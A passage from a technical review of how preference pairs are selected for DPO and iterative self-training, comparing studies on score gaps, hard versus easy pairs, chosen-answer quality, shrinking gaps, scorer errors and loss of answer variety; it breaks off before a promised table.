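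Seven answers can form 21 pairs, so Xiao and colleagues built 21 datasets and trained each of the four starting models separately on each one, producing 84 trained models. Each dataset had one pair per prompt, so differences in the amount of training can't explain the results.

Llama 3 8B Instruct started with a length-controlled win rate of 23.75%. Training it to prefer answers scoring $\mu+2\sigma$ to those scoring $\mu-2\sigma$ raised the rate to 48.18%. Using rejected answers at $\mu+\sigma$ instead, which left a gap of only one standard deviation, raised it to 34.63%. Preferring the highest-scoring answer to the lowest gave 43.11%. The small gap therefore helped less than the larger ones, though the widest gap wasn't the best. None of the 84 trained models did worse than its starting point.

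Xiao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 400 samples per prompt. The table shows length-controlled win rates in percent.

| Rejected answer | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: $\mu+2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.01 | 39.35 |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.09 | 50.71 |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.27 | 48.41 |
| $\mu$ | 48.21 | 46.79 |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.32 | 35.15 |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.42 | – |

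The results changed fairly little when the rejected answer was anywhere from average to two standard deviations below average. They dropped sharply when it was closer to the chosen answer, as expected from the calculation of label accuracy. But that calculation can't explain why they also dropped by 7 to 11 points when the rejected answer was the worst of 400.

Xiao and colleagues attribute that drop to overfitting. Training the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one gave the lowest training loss they recorded, but not the best model. They also argue mathematically that a very wide score gap leaves little to learn, because they put that gap inside DPO's sigmoid function. This confuses two measures of difficulty, the score gap and the implicit margin. The sigmoid contains the implicit margin, which starts at 0 however wide the score gap is.

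Squeezing is another possible explanation. The worst of 400 answers may be a rare kind of failure, and training the model to make an already unlikely answer even less likely can also lower the probability of good answers. Xiao and colleagues didn't check what these lowest-scoring answers looked like or where the probability went.

One practical recipe uses the best of all the samples as the chosen answer and the worst of five as the rejected one. Performance mostly improved as the total number of samples rose from 5 to 200. Under the usual rule of pairing the best sample with the worst, the length-controlled win rate rose from 45.23% with 5 samples to 46.88% with 20, but fell to 42.01% with 400.

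The advantage over standard practice is less certain than the failure of small gaps. Xiao and colleagues got 45.23% from the usual five-sample recipe, but they cite another group's result of 48.2% with the same recipe and starting model. The two implementations therefore differ by about as much as the old and new rules do, while wide and narrow gaps differ by more than 13 points.

### Why the Direct Nash Optimization sweep looks flat

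The score gap seemed to matter much less when Tsai and colleagues varied its minimum in Direct Nash Optimization. The table gives ratings on their 0-to-6 rubric and, in the last column, Llama's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o after three rounds.

| Minimum gap | Pairs | Average chosen score | Average rejected score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.78 | 3.70 | 36.60% |
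| 2 | 55,402 | 5.81 | 3.39 | 37.72% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 5.79 | 2.01 | 38.99% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.82 | 1.42 | 37.38% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 5.97 | 0.92 | 38.13% |

These results don't contradict the Sweet Spot results, because no version was trained mainly on small gaps. Even with a minimum gap of 1 point, the average was 2.1 points. The sweep therefore compares fairly wide gaps with very wide ones, and label accuracy should change little across that range.

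The comparison is harder to interpret because the versions also differed in their number of pairs. The last version used about 1% as many pairs as the first but did at least as well. The model may have learned more from each wide-gap pair, or most of the 148,764 pairs may have been redundant. The number of updates also varied with the number of pairs, up to a limit of 2,000 per round. Tsai and colleagues trained each version only once and included none without a minimum gap.

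### How much the chosen answer matters

The chosen answers in that sweep were almost equally good in every version, which may be another reason the results changed so little. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that DPO depends mainly on the quality of the chosen answer. They started from a supervised fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B model and averaged results over three random seeds.

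In one experiment, a reward model ranked five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. Training with the best answer as chosen and the worst as rejected gave a length-controlled win rate of 36.5%. The win rate was 33.6% when the rejected answer was the second-best instead, and 25.8% when the rejected answer was still the worst but the chosen one was the second-worst.

But improving the chosen answer also widens the gap between it and the rejected one. To separate the two effects, Pan and colleagues built some datasets with the same chosen answers but different rejected ones, and others with similar gaps but better or worse chosen answers. The scores come from the reward model, and higher is better.

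| Average chosen score | Average gap | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

Improving the chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed about the same. Widening the gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen answers were identical. This is the clearest evidence that some of the apparent benefit of a wide gap comes from the higher quality of the chosen answer.

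Their theory suggests why. Let $\pi_w(y)$ be how often answer $y$ appears among the chosen answers to a prompt, and $\pi_l(y)$ how often it appears among the rejected ones. If the two answers in each pair are independent draws, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose a good answer makes up 20% of the chosen answers and 10% of the rejected ones, a ratio of 2. Making the other rejected answers worse doesn't change that ratio. But if the chosen and rejected answers have nearly the same distribution, every ratio is close to 1 and the policy learns almost nothing. Rejected answers therefore need to differ enough from the chosen ones, though making them worse beyond that point may not help much.

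Pan and colleagues go further and show that DPO can come close to plain supervised fine-tuning when the chosen answers are fixed and the rejected answers are sampled at random from the current policy. With a small $\beta$, every pair has nearly the same weight, and the pushes on the rejected answers average to zero, as in the earlier calculation for the likelihood term. This leaves mostly the push towards the chosen answers. On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO reached 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for supervised training on the chosen answers.

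Iterative DPO normally rejects the policy's worst samples rather than random ones, so the pushes away from them don't average to zero. Rejected answers clearly helped in the earlier GSM8K experiments, where DPO with a likelihood term gained far more than supervised training on the chosen solutions alone.

The source of the rejected answers also matters. Pan and colleagues mixed in pairs whose rejected answers came from the policy itself. When these pairs made up 10% of the data, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. That 4.9-point gain is larger than the 2.9 points they got from making the rejected answers as bad as possible. When the chosen answers were poor, mixing in these pairs raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

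### Dropping the hardest pairs

Gao and colleagues conclude that hard pairs harm model performance. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback and in Argilla-7k, a smaller and cleaner dataset, by validation loss. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters did better after training on the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs than on all of them. Sorting the easy pairs by difficulty made little further difference.

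Selective DPO, the method Gao and colleagues propose, trains on only the easiest pairs, which for UltraFeedback meant half the dataset. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.1% with Mistral 7B and 24.9% with Llama 3 8B, compared with 15.1% and 18.2% for ordinary DPO. They took the ordinary DPO figures from another paper, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Selecting the pairs also requires training six models on half the data each, which takes as much compute as three full training runs.

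One paper argues that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on growing shares of Argilla-7k, starting with the easiest pairs. The 3-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 64% of pairs, and the 14-billion-parameter model with the easiest 81%. Each size had ten runs, but these percentages are approximate because they are the peaks of fitted curves. Ranking pairs by their difficulty for the 3-billion-parameter model also helped the 7-billion-parameter model, though less than the larger model's own ranking did. Difficulty therefore seems to depend partly on the pair and partly on the model.

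Wrong labels could also make pairs hard. Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs and found no improvement. This result can rule out only that most of those labels were wrong. If 30% had been wrong, reversing them all would have left 70% wrong.

A more selective test reversed a label only when a reward model scored the rejected response higher. This raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama, which suggests that label noise isn't the main cause of the harm from hard pairs, provided the reward model is accurate. But hard pairs did more damage in UltraFeedback, which is known to contain labelling errors, than in the cleaner dataset, so noise probably accounts for some of the harm.

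Dropping hard pairs can also remove useful material. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K was 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute the Selective DPO result partly to the loss of mathematics pairs, many of which are hard, and partly to correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised accuracy to 28.6%. The other three models also scored lower on GSM8K with Selective DPO than with ordinary DPO, by 0.8 to 6.1 points.

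### Keeping only the hardest pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend almost the opposite. They train on the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins. The table shows length-controlled win rates in percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, which scored 2.57% before DPO.

| Dataset | Smallest-margin 10% | Random 10% | All pairs | Selective DPO, 10% |
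|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.84 | 16.58 |
| Skywork | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.13 | 17.46 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41 | 17.53 | 18.44 | 16.69 |
| RLHFlow | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.74 | 18.09 |

The smallest-margin pairs beat a random selection on all four datasets, but only by 0.9 to 1.3 points. A win rate near 18% on 805 prompts has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, so no single comparison is convincing. A random tenth of the pairs also did nearly as well as the full dataset, or better. The results are stronger evidence that these datasets contain many redundant pairs than that hard pairs teach more.

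Qi and colleagues argue that a pair with a small margin gets more weight in the DPO gradient. This is true of the margin under the policy being trained, but they measure it with a different model, which has already gone through preference training. Under the policy they train, every margin starts at 0. Their ranking also puts negative margins first, although their analysis calls these pairs undesirable because the model prefers the rejected answer.

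This measure is nearly the same as Gao's, despite the different names, because a small or negative margin under a model trained with DPO means a high DPO loss. Selective DPO would therefore tend to drop the pairs that Qi and colleagues keep.

The amount of training may explain part of the conflict, since hard pairs may do less damage in a shorter run. A tenth of UltraFeedback is about 6,100 pairs, while Selective DPO uses about 30,500. The models that measure difficulty also differ. Gao's models were trained on the rest of the same dataset, so a high loss marks a pair that goes against the dataset's pattern. Qi's model was trained on other data, so a small margin may only show that the dataset's preferences differ from the model's.

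The Selective DPO column in the table isn't a fair test of Gao's method. It uses only 10% of the pairs, and Gao and colleagues found that keeping only a small share of very easy pairs works poorly. Qi and colleagues also say the method selects pairs with large margins and low reward-model uncertainty, which isn't the procedure Gao and colleagues describe.

### A supervised loss for small-gap pairs

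A pair can contain a good answer even if comparing its two answers is uninformative. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. Their method, MixDPO, first trains with DPO on pairs with clear score gaps, from widest to narrowest. It then applies an ordinary supervised loss to the chosen answers in pairs with gaps below 0.5, which make up about 7,400 of UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs.

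With Llama 3 8B, MixDPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO. These figures aren't comparable with Gao's because GPT-4.1 was the judge. MixDPO did worse than DPO on Arena-Hard, scoring 16.6% compared with 20.4%.

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 lowered the length-controlled win rate to 6.5%, and a threshold of 1.5 lowered it further to 3.8%, almost the same as before preference training. A higher threshold leaves fewer pairs for DPO and gives the model more answers to imitate. Many of those answers may be mediocre, since the gap between two answers can be small whether both are good or both are poor.

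Pang and colleagues justify the method by citing the risk of likelihood displacement. But that risk depends on how similar the answers are, and a small score gap is only a rough sign of similarity, since two very different essays can both score 4. They mention embedding distance as a possible measure of difficulty but use the score gap, which requires no extra computation.

### What carries over to self-generated pairs

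The Sweet Spot experiments and the Direct Nash Optimization sweep used self-generated pairs, except that the sweep also included the teacher's answers. The results for Selective DPO and implicit-margin selection come from fixed datasets, as do most of the results for MixDPO and chosen-answer quality. All these experiments used models released in 2023 or 2024 with at most 14 billion parameters.

Hard pairs may be a different kind of data in the two settings. UltraFeedback contains answers from many models, so a pair may be hard because its answers are unlike anything the policy would write. A policy's own answers tend to resemble each other much more, as the AIPO measurements showed. Hard self-generated pairs are therefore more likely to be near-duplicates, which carry a higher risk of displacement. In Razin's refusal experiment, which used self-generated pairs, removing the pairs with the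 most similar answers made refusals rise instead of fall. This is good evidence for dropping such pairs, but it doesn't show that pairs with a high validation loss should be dropped too.

Pang and colleagues tried both methods on self-generated data, using pairs that another group had built from Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers. Ordinary DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 19.5% and MixDPO 29.0%, while Selective DPO reached only 3.3%. This supports using a supervised loss on small-gap pairs in an iterative loop. It doesn't settle much about Selective DPO, because a score that far below ordinary DPO could come from a fault in the run or unsuitable settings, and Pang and colleagues report only one result.

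It is also unclear whether the share of self-generated pairs a model can learn from rises or falls with model size. On a fixed dataset, a larger model seems able to learn from more of the pairs than a smaller one. But when models write their own pairs, the larger model also writes better answers, which may be harder to tell apart.

Pan's advice to improve the chosen answer is harder to follow in a self-generated loop, because the chosen answer can be no better than the policy's best sample. Drawing more samples helps, but it also widens the gap between the chosen and rejected answers unless the developer selects the rejected answer separately, as Xiao and colleagues do. For a single round on self-generated pairs, their results favour pairing a high-scoring chosen answer with a rejected answer that is clearly worse but not an extreme failure, roughly two to four standard deviations lower.

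Those standard deviations are specific to each prompt, so the rule can produce a pair even when all the answers are almost equally good. If quality varies only a quarter as much as the scorer's errors, a gap of four standard deviations gives the right label 76% of the time. A developer using this rule therefore also needs a minimum gap on the scorer's scale, or some other check that the answers differ in quality.

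## What happens to the pairs as the model improves?

A minimum score gap keeps unreliable pairs out of the training data, but fewer pairs may pass it as the policy improves. Improvement can also weaken the data by making the chosen and rejected answers more alike and by causing the scorer to put more of the pairs in the wrong order. These effects often occur together, but they have different causes, and some of them can be signs of success.

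### Prompts that stop producing pairs

An answer checker can only supply a pair if the samples include both a right and a wrong answer. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$ and writes $n$ independent answers, the chance of getting both is

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n.$$

*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) uses the same arithmetic for GRPO, where a group of answers with identical rewards produces no gradient. A developer could instead keep sampling until both a right and a wrong answer appear. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that this takes $1/(p(1-p))-1$ samples on average. Pairing every right answer with every wrong one gives an average of $n(n-1)p(1-p)$ pairs per prompt.

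| Success rate | Chance of a pair, 8 samples | Chance of a pair, 30 samples | Average pairs, 8 samples | Samples needed to get both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | Over 99.9% | 14 | 3 |
| 90% | 57% | 96% | 5.0 | 10 |
| 99% | 8% | 26% | 0.55 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 3% | 0.06 | 1,000 |

The formulas are symmetric, so a prompt the policy solves 10% of the time gives the same figures as one it solves 90% of the time. Hard prompts therefore become more productive at first as the policy improves.

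The supply of pairs depends on how accuracy is distributed across prompts, not just on the average. If a policy with 90% average accuracy solves every prompt 90% of the time, drawing eight samples per prompt gives a pair for 57% of prompts. If it always solves nine tenths of the prompts and never solves the rest, no prompt gives a pair.

In GRPO, the signal from a prompt fades as wrong answers become rare. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, without a KL penalty, the gradient from one prompt is at most $M\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards (+1 or −1) and $M$ limits how sharply the answers' probabilities respond to the parameters. With eight answers, an even split gives $\sigma=1$, and seven right and one wrong give 0.66. In DPO, a pair starts with full weight even if its rejected answer was the only wrong one of the eight, but the model eventually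 stops producing new pairs.

A reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so its scores almost always yield a pair. Pairs from a reward model run out only if the recipe requires a minimum gap between the two scores or a minimum score for the chosen answer.

### Pair counts in Direct Nash Optimization

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) has both requirements, and Tsai and colleagues counted the new pairs in each round. The table also includes counts from the original paper, *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), which trained a different fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B with GPT-4 Turbo as teacher and rater. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from percentages Tsai and colleagues report.

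| Run and round | Teacher's answer chosen | Policy's answer chosen over teacher's | Both answers from the policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 1 | 42,576 | 2,273 | 19,129 | 63,978 |
| Mistral, 2 | 20,450 | 5,518 | 24,943 | 50,911 |
| Mistral, 3 | 6,268 | 2,581 | 18,412 | 27,261 |
| Llama, 1 | 25,093 | 2,373 | ≈21,540 | ≈49,010 |
| Llama, 2 | 12,852 | 11,342 | ≈14,060 | ≈38,250 |
| Llama, 3 | 6,057 | 7,602 | ≈7,740 | ≈21,400 |
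| Original, 1 | 30,700 | 4,200 | 25,900 | 60,800 |
| Original, 2 | 20,300 | 19,400 | 62,900 | 102,600 |
| Original, 3 | 7,100 | 32,400 | 10,900 | 50,400 |

Mistral's total number of pairs fell by 57%, but nearly all of the drop came from pairs in which the teacher's answer won. The number of pairs between two of Mistral's own answers was almost the same in the third round as in the first. The number between two of Llama's own answers fell by almost two thirds. So of the two new runs, only Llama's shows the kind of steady shortage that a loop without a teacher would face.

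In the original run, the number of pairs rose in the second round and then fell. This is expected of a policy that starts out weak, because a prompt gives $k(6-k)$ pairs if $k$ of its six answers are good enough to be chosen and the others are all bad enough to be rejected. That is 5 pairs for one good answer, 9 for three, 5 for five and none for six. The policy's average rating in that run rose from 3.46 to 4.61 and then 5.25 out of 6.

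These counts are a rough guide to how much the policy's answers had converged. Each round used different prompts, which may not have been equally hard. GPT-4o also rated all six answers to a prompt side by side, so a better set of policy answers could lower the teacher's rating. In the Llama run, the teacher's average fell from 4.86 to 4.26 even though its answers had been written in advance. The selection rule also inflates the number of pairs in which the policy's answer beats the teacher's, because it accepts a smaller lead for those pairs.

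The average gap within the selected pairs is even less informative, because the rule excludes pairs with narrow gaps. For Mistral, the average was 3.09 points, then 3.10, then 2.51, while the number of pairs fell by more than half.

### Answers that grow alike

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, measured the gap more directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds of self-rewarding DPO, with 5,000 prompts per round, and had GPT-4o-mini rate both answers in each pair the policy selected. The average score gap shrank ninefold over the four rounds. The chosen and rejected answers also became more similar, measured by the cosine similarity of their last-layer features.

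They argue that this similarity makes the DPO gradient vanish. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's internal representations of the two answers, their theorem states that

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\rVert\le C\,\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert.$$

The left side is the size of the direction factor in the DPO gradient. $C$ is the fastest rate at which an answer's gradient changes along the straight line between the two representations. If the representations converge and $C$ stays bounded, the two gradients cancel.

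The proof assumes that each answer corresponds to exactly one representation and that the gradient varies smoothly with it. It also treats the conversion from text to representation as independent of the parameters being trained, although the same network produces the representations. $C$ is finite for any given pair, but the proof doesn't show that it stays bounded as the answers converge. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two representations, so a value near 1 doesn't guarantee that the distance in the theorem is small.

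Text also comes in discrete tokens, so at the first token where two answers differ, DPO pushes the chosen token's score up and the rejected token's score down by equal amounts, however similar the answers are in meaning. The gradient can vanish only if later tokens cancel this push, so it is more likely to shrink than to vanish. By the formula in the previous section, a cosine of 0.99 between the gradients of the two answers makes the initial DPO gradient a tenth as large as a cosine of 0 would.

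Even that doesn't necessarily slow training, because common optimizers such as Adam divide each update by the recent size of the gradients. If every pair's gradient shrinks by the same factor, the updates stay about the same size. Similar answers do more harm when the useful part of the gradient shrinks but the noise doesn't.

The results don't show a collapse either. The table gives length-controlled win rates in percent for ordinary self-rewarding training, with GPT-4o as the judge.

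| Model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.99 | 3.93 | 2.74 | 2.57 | 3.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.73 | 13.29 | 17.00 | 17.54 | 19.92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.96 | 29.42 | 33.51 | 33.14 | 35.57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.45 | 19.82 | 21.66 | 20.24 | 21.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.72 | 17.98 | 18.97 | 26.15 | 25.48 |

Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the ninefold drop, was still improving in the fourth round, although its gains got smaller overall. Qwen stopped improving after the second round. Wang and colleagues' method, which takes most of its rejected answers from the starting model, did better than ordinary self-rewarding on all five models. This suggests wider gaps between chosen and rejected answers help, though the method also changes the chosen answers.

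The ninefold drop may also overstate how similar the answers had become, because one model built the pairs and another measured the gap. Suppose two answers differ by $d$ points on GPT-4o-mini's scale and the policy picks the better one with probability $a$. The average measured gap is then $(2a-1)d$. If $a$ fell from 75% to 55%, the gap would shrink fivefold even if $d$ stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues found that a self-rewarding model's two internal scorers disagreed on about half of all pairs, which makes such low accuracy plausible. The rise in similarity suggests that the answers did converge, but it doesn't show by how much.

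### More labels in the wrong order

A scorer makes more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. Suppose their true qualities differ by $g$, and each score contains an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The scorer then puts them in the wrong order with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{g}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

For a true gap of 1.8, this is about 10%. If the gap shrinks to 0.2, it rises to 44%. This calculation starts from the true gap, which shrinks as the policy's answers converge, whereas the earlier calculation of label accuracy started from the gap between two scores, which a developer can see.

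The share of correct labels exceeds the share of wrong ones by 80 percentage points in the first case and by 11 in the second. If the other noise in the gradient stays the same, a developer would need about 50 times as many of the closer pairs to get an equally clear signal.

Random mistakes on close pairs do little harm, though, because it matters little which of two nearly equal answers the policy learns to prefer. A biased scorer is more dangerous. Suppose the worse answer is longer and gets an undeserved bonus of 0.5. The error rate rises from 10% to 18% when the true gap is 1.8, but from 44% to 58% when it is 0.2, and every wrong label favours the longer answer. As answers become equally good, the scorer's biases determine more of the labels, and the policy increasingly learns those biases.

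Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence in *Mind the Gap* that a fixed scorer becomes less useful as answers improve. They measured how much average accuracy rises when a verifier, a model that judges answers, filters out the ones it rates poorly. With Llama 2 and Qwen 2 models of several sizes, a given verifier raised accuracy less when a more capable model wrote the answers. They attribute this to the more capable model's errors being harder to detect. But part of the decline is unavoidable, because even a perfect verifier can add at most 1 percentage point to a model that is already 99% accurate.

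*Direct Nash Optimization* gives weak evidence, from ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset, that removing close pairs helps. Dropping pairs with a score gap of less than 1 point out of 10 left 42,000 of 63,000 pairs and raised the raw win rate from 9.60% to 11.60%. The filtered run had fewer training steps, so extra training can't explain its advantage. But the difference is only 2 percentage points, and removing close pairs also changes which prompts and answers the policy learns from.

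### Loss of variety

A model's answers can become more similar because they are all good or because the policy has stopped trying alternatives. Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, looked for the second cause in Mistral 7B. After initial fine-tuning, they trained the model for several rounds on commonsense questions, mathematics and code, using iterative DPO, repeated supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, or a mixture of the two. They determined which answers were correct by comparing them with known solutions.

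After each round they sampled 50 answers per problem and measured variety in three ways:

- the share of distinct word sequences
- the difference in meaning between answers, using sentence embeddings
- for GSM8K, the share of distinct equations

Both right and wrong answers became less varied under all three training methods. Iterative DPO kept slightly more variety in meaning than supervised fine-tuning did, and it raised accuracy on GSM8K by 9.2 points to 71.0%. Someone measuring only accuracy would therefore have missed the loss of variety. The loss among wrong answers matters particularly for DPO, because the rejected answers in more and more pairs are then the same few mistakes.

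Wu and colleagues also asked whether the policy had learned to solve new problems. They took the problems that a later model solved with its single most likely answer and the initial fine-tuned model did not, then gave the initial model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them at least once. They conclude that the training mainly taught the policy to select answers it could already produce.

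That conclusion is reasonable for GSM8K, but one success in 64 attempts is a lenient standard. A model that gets a problem right 5% of the time has a 96% chance of meeting it, and on multiple-choice questions some of those successes are guesses. Making the model reliable on such problems is a large practical improvement, even if it isn't a new ability.

Wu and colleagues report another possible drawback in models trained on GSM8K and tested on algebra problems from MATH. Iterative DPO raised overall accuracy but widened the relative gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest problems. They say the gains came at the expense of hard problems, but the wider gap alone doesn't show this. The gap would also widen if accuracy improved on both, for example from 50% to 60% on easy problems and from 10% to 11% on hard ones.

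A model can lose variety in wording and still be able to find a right answer. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen 1.5 models on answers that passed the model's own filter. On GSM8K, the benefit of this filtering fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems when given a few attempts but fewer when given many, so it could no longer solve some problems that it once could.

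They then repeated the experiment on that model with different scorers. When they used the known solutions to choose which answers to keep, the share of problems solved within many attempts didn't fall. When they used the 72-billion-parameter model instead, the share fell again. A stronger but imperfect scorer still accepts some wrong answers, and the policy can learn to produce them. The results suggest that scoring errors, rather than repeated training, caused the loss of solvable problems.

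Correct labels may not be enough to preserve variety over longer training. In *B-STaR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B on MATH for nine rounds, keeping only solutions with the right final answer. The share of distinct equations dropped sharply. The number of problems for which the model found several different right solutions rose at first and then fell, and the share it could solve at least once dropped nearly to the level of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Adding a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, helped preserve variety. These results could differ from Song's because the problems were harder or because there were more rounds.

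Both studies used supervised training on selected answers, and Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, but neither used DPO. Only Wu and colleagues directly measured a loss of variety in iterative DPO.

### Is a shrinking gap a fault?

A shrinking score gap is expected even if the scorer is perfect and training works exactly as intended. Suppose the reward $r$ stays fixed and the policy is the original model reweighted by $e^{sr}$. As before, $s$ is $1/\beta$ after one round at its optimum and grows with every round that resets the reference. The average reward then grows at the rate

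$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[r]=\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}(r).$$

How much the rewards of the policy's own answers vary limits how fast it can improve. Once those answers all get the same reward, reweighting them can't raise the average reward, and the policy has converged.

This can happen in a single round. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, training raised the best answer's share from 10% to 98%. Because training succeeded, the standard deviation of the reward fell from 0.34 to 0.07.

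But the variance would also be close to zero if the policy gave the middle answer 99% of the time. That policy has stopped learning too, even though a better answer exists and the scorer would rate it higher. You can't tell the two cases apart from a small score gap, a shortage of pairs, or the shrinking gains that Pang and colleagues saw on GSM8K.

The ninefold drop in the gap during Llama's self-rewarding run was probably partly convergence, since the model kept improving as the gap narrowed. The model can't have fully converged on the best available answers, because Wang and colleagues' method took the same starting model to a length-controlled win rate of 27.94%, compared with 19.92% for the self-rewarding run.

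### Telling success from lost variety

With an answer checker, the simplest test is to separate the prompts that produce no pair into those where every answer was right and those where every answer was wrong. The model has little left to learn from the first group. For the second group, a developer can sample the starting model many times on each prompt. If it solves some prompts that the current policy no longer solves in the same number of attempts, training has removed useful variety from the policy's answers.

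Three figures on a fixed set of held-out prompts give a fuller picture:

- average accuracy over all samples
- accuracy when the training scorer picks one of 32 samples
- the share of prompts with at least one right answer among the 32

The difference between the first two is how much the policy can still learn from its own samples with this scorer, and the difference between the first and the third is how much it could learn with a perfect one. The numbers in this table are invented to show the patterns.

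| Policy | Average | Scorer's pick | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 75% | 92% |
| Has learned the task | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| Has lost variety | 74% | 75% | 77% |
| Has outgrown the scorer | 75% | 76% | 92% |

In the last three rows, the scorer's pick is only 1 point better than the average, so further rounds with the same scorer would add little. The third column shows why. The policy that has lost variety can no longer solve problems that the starting model could. The policy that has outgrown its scorer still writes right answers to most of the problems it usually gets wrong, but the scorer can't pick them out. A better scorer could improve this policy further.

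Zeng and colleagues tracked stricter versions of similar measures. They counted a problem as solved only if the model found several different correct solutions, which reduces the effect of lucky guesses. They also checked whether the scorer's top few choices were all correct. On MATH, this second measure kept rising while variety fell, which they take as a sign that variety was limiting progress. But a policy that is correct more often will raise this measure even if the scorer picks at random, so the measure needs to be compared with average accuracy.

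Open-ended prompts need an independent scorer in place of the checker. The developer should also have it re-rate a fixed set of old answers each round. In the DNO runs, the ratings of the teacher's answers fell by as much as 0.6 points even though the answers had not changed. Drift that large could hide a change in the policy or be mistaken for one.

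## Can pairs be kept informative from round to round?

If better answers exist and the scorer can recognise them, a developer can try to keep the pairs useful by changing which answers go into a pair, how the policy samples, which prompts it receives, or how the loss treats each pair. If the policy has already learned all it can from the scorer, a shortage of good pairs doesn't need fixing.

### What a training step on one pair is worth

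Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, estimated how much a single DPO step on a pair improves the policy's average answer. Let $q_w$ and $q_l$ be the real quality of the chosen and rejected answers. If the gradients of their log-probabilities have the same length $\lVert g\rVert$ and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$, the estimate becomes

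$$\text{gain}\approx\beta\,\lVert g\rVert^2\,\sigma(-z)\,(1-c)\,(q_w-q_l).$$

This combines three of the earlier measures of difficulty. Pairs that are hard because the implicit margin $z$ is small or negative produce a larger gain than easy pairs, while pairs that are hard because their answers are similar or close in quality produce a smaller one. Reducing the quality gap from 2 to 0.2 and raising the cosine from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the gain fiftyfold. If the scorer ranked the answers in the wrong order, the last factor is negative and the step makes the policy worse.

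Jin and colleagues assume that $c$ is close to zero, which is doubtful for a policy whose answers have become similar. The formula also assumes that the current policy wrote both answers. If the policy would now almost never write the rejected answer, making that answer even less likely improves the policy little.

Pairing a fresh answer with an old one widens the quality gap between them, which makes the label more reliable but the pair less relevant to what the policy now writes. Suppose the starting model's answers have an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After several rounds, the policy's answers average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The scorer then orders two fresh answers correctly only 59% of the time. Pairing a fresh answer with an old one and always preferring the fresh one gives the right label 92%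 of the time. But the average old answer is now five of the policy's standard deviations below its current average. The policy would write something that bad less than once in a million attempts, so the pair trains it to avoid answers it already almost never produces.

### Taking rejected answers from an old model

Temporal Self-Rewarding, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, accepts some loss of relevance to keep the contrast wide. Each round uses 5,000 new prompts and works as follows:

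1. The current policy and the starting model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current policy grades all 14.
2. The current policy's best answer becomes the chosen one. The starting model's worst answer becomes the rejected one, unless the current policy wrote something with an equal or lower grade.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a provisional next model.
4. The provisional model writes seven more answers, and the current policy grades them. If the best of these beats the chosen answer, it replaces it.
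5. DPO on the upgraded pairs, starting again from the current policy, produces the real next model.

The table shows raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, with the length-controlled rate after the last round.

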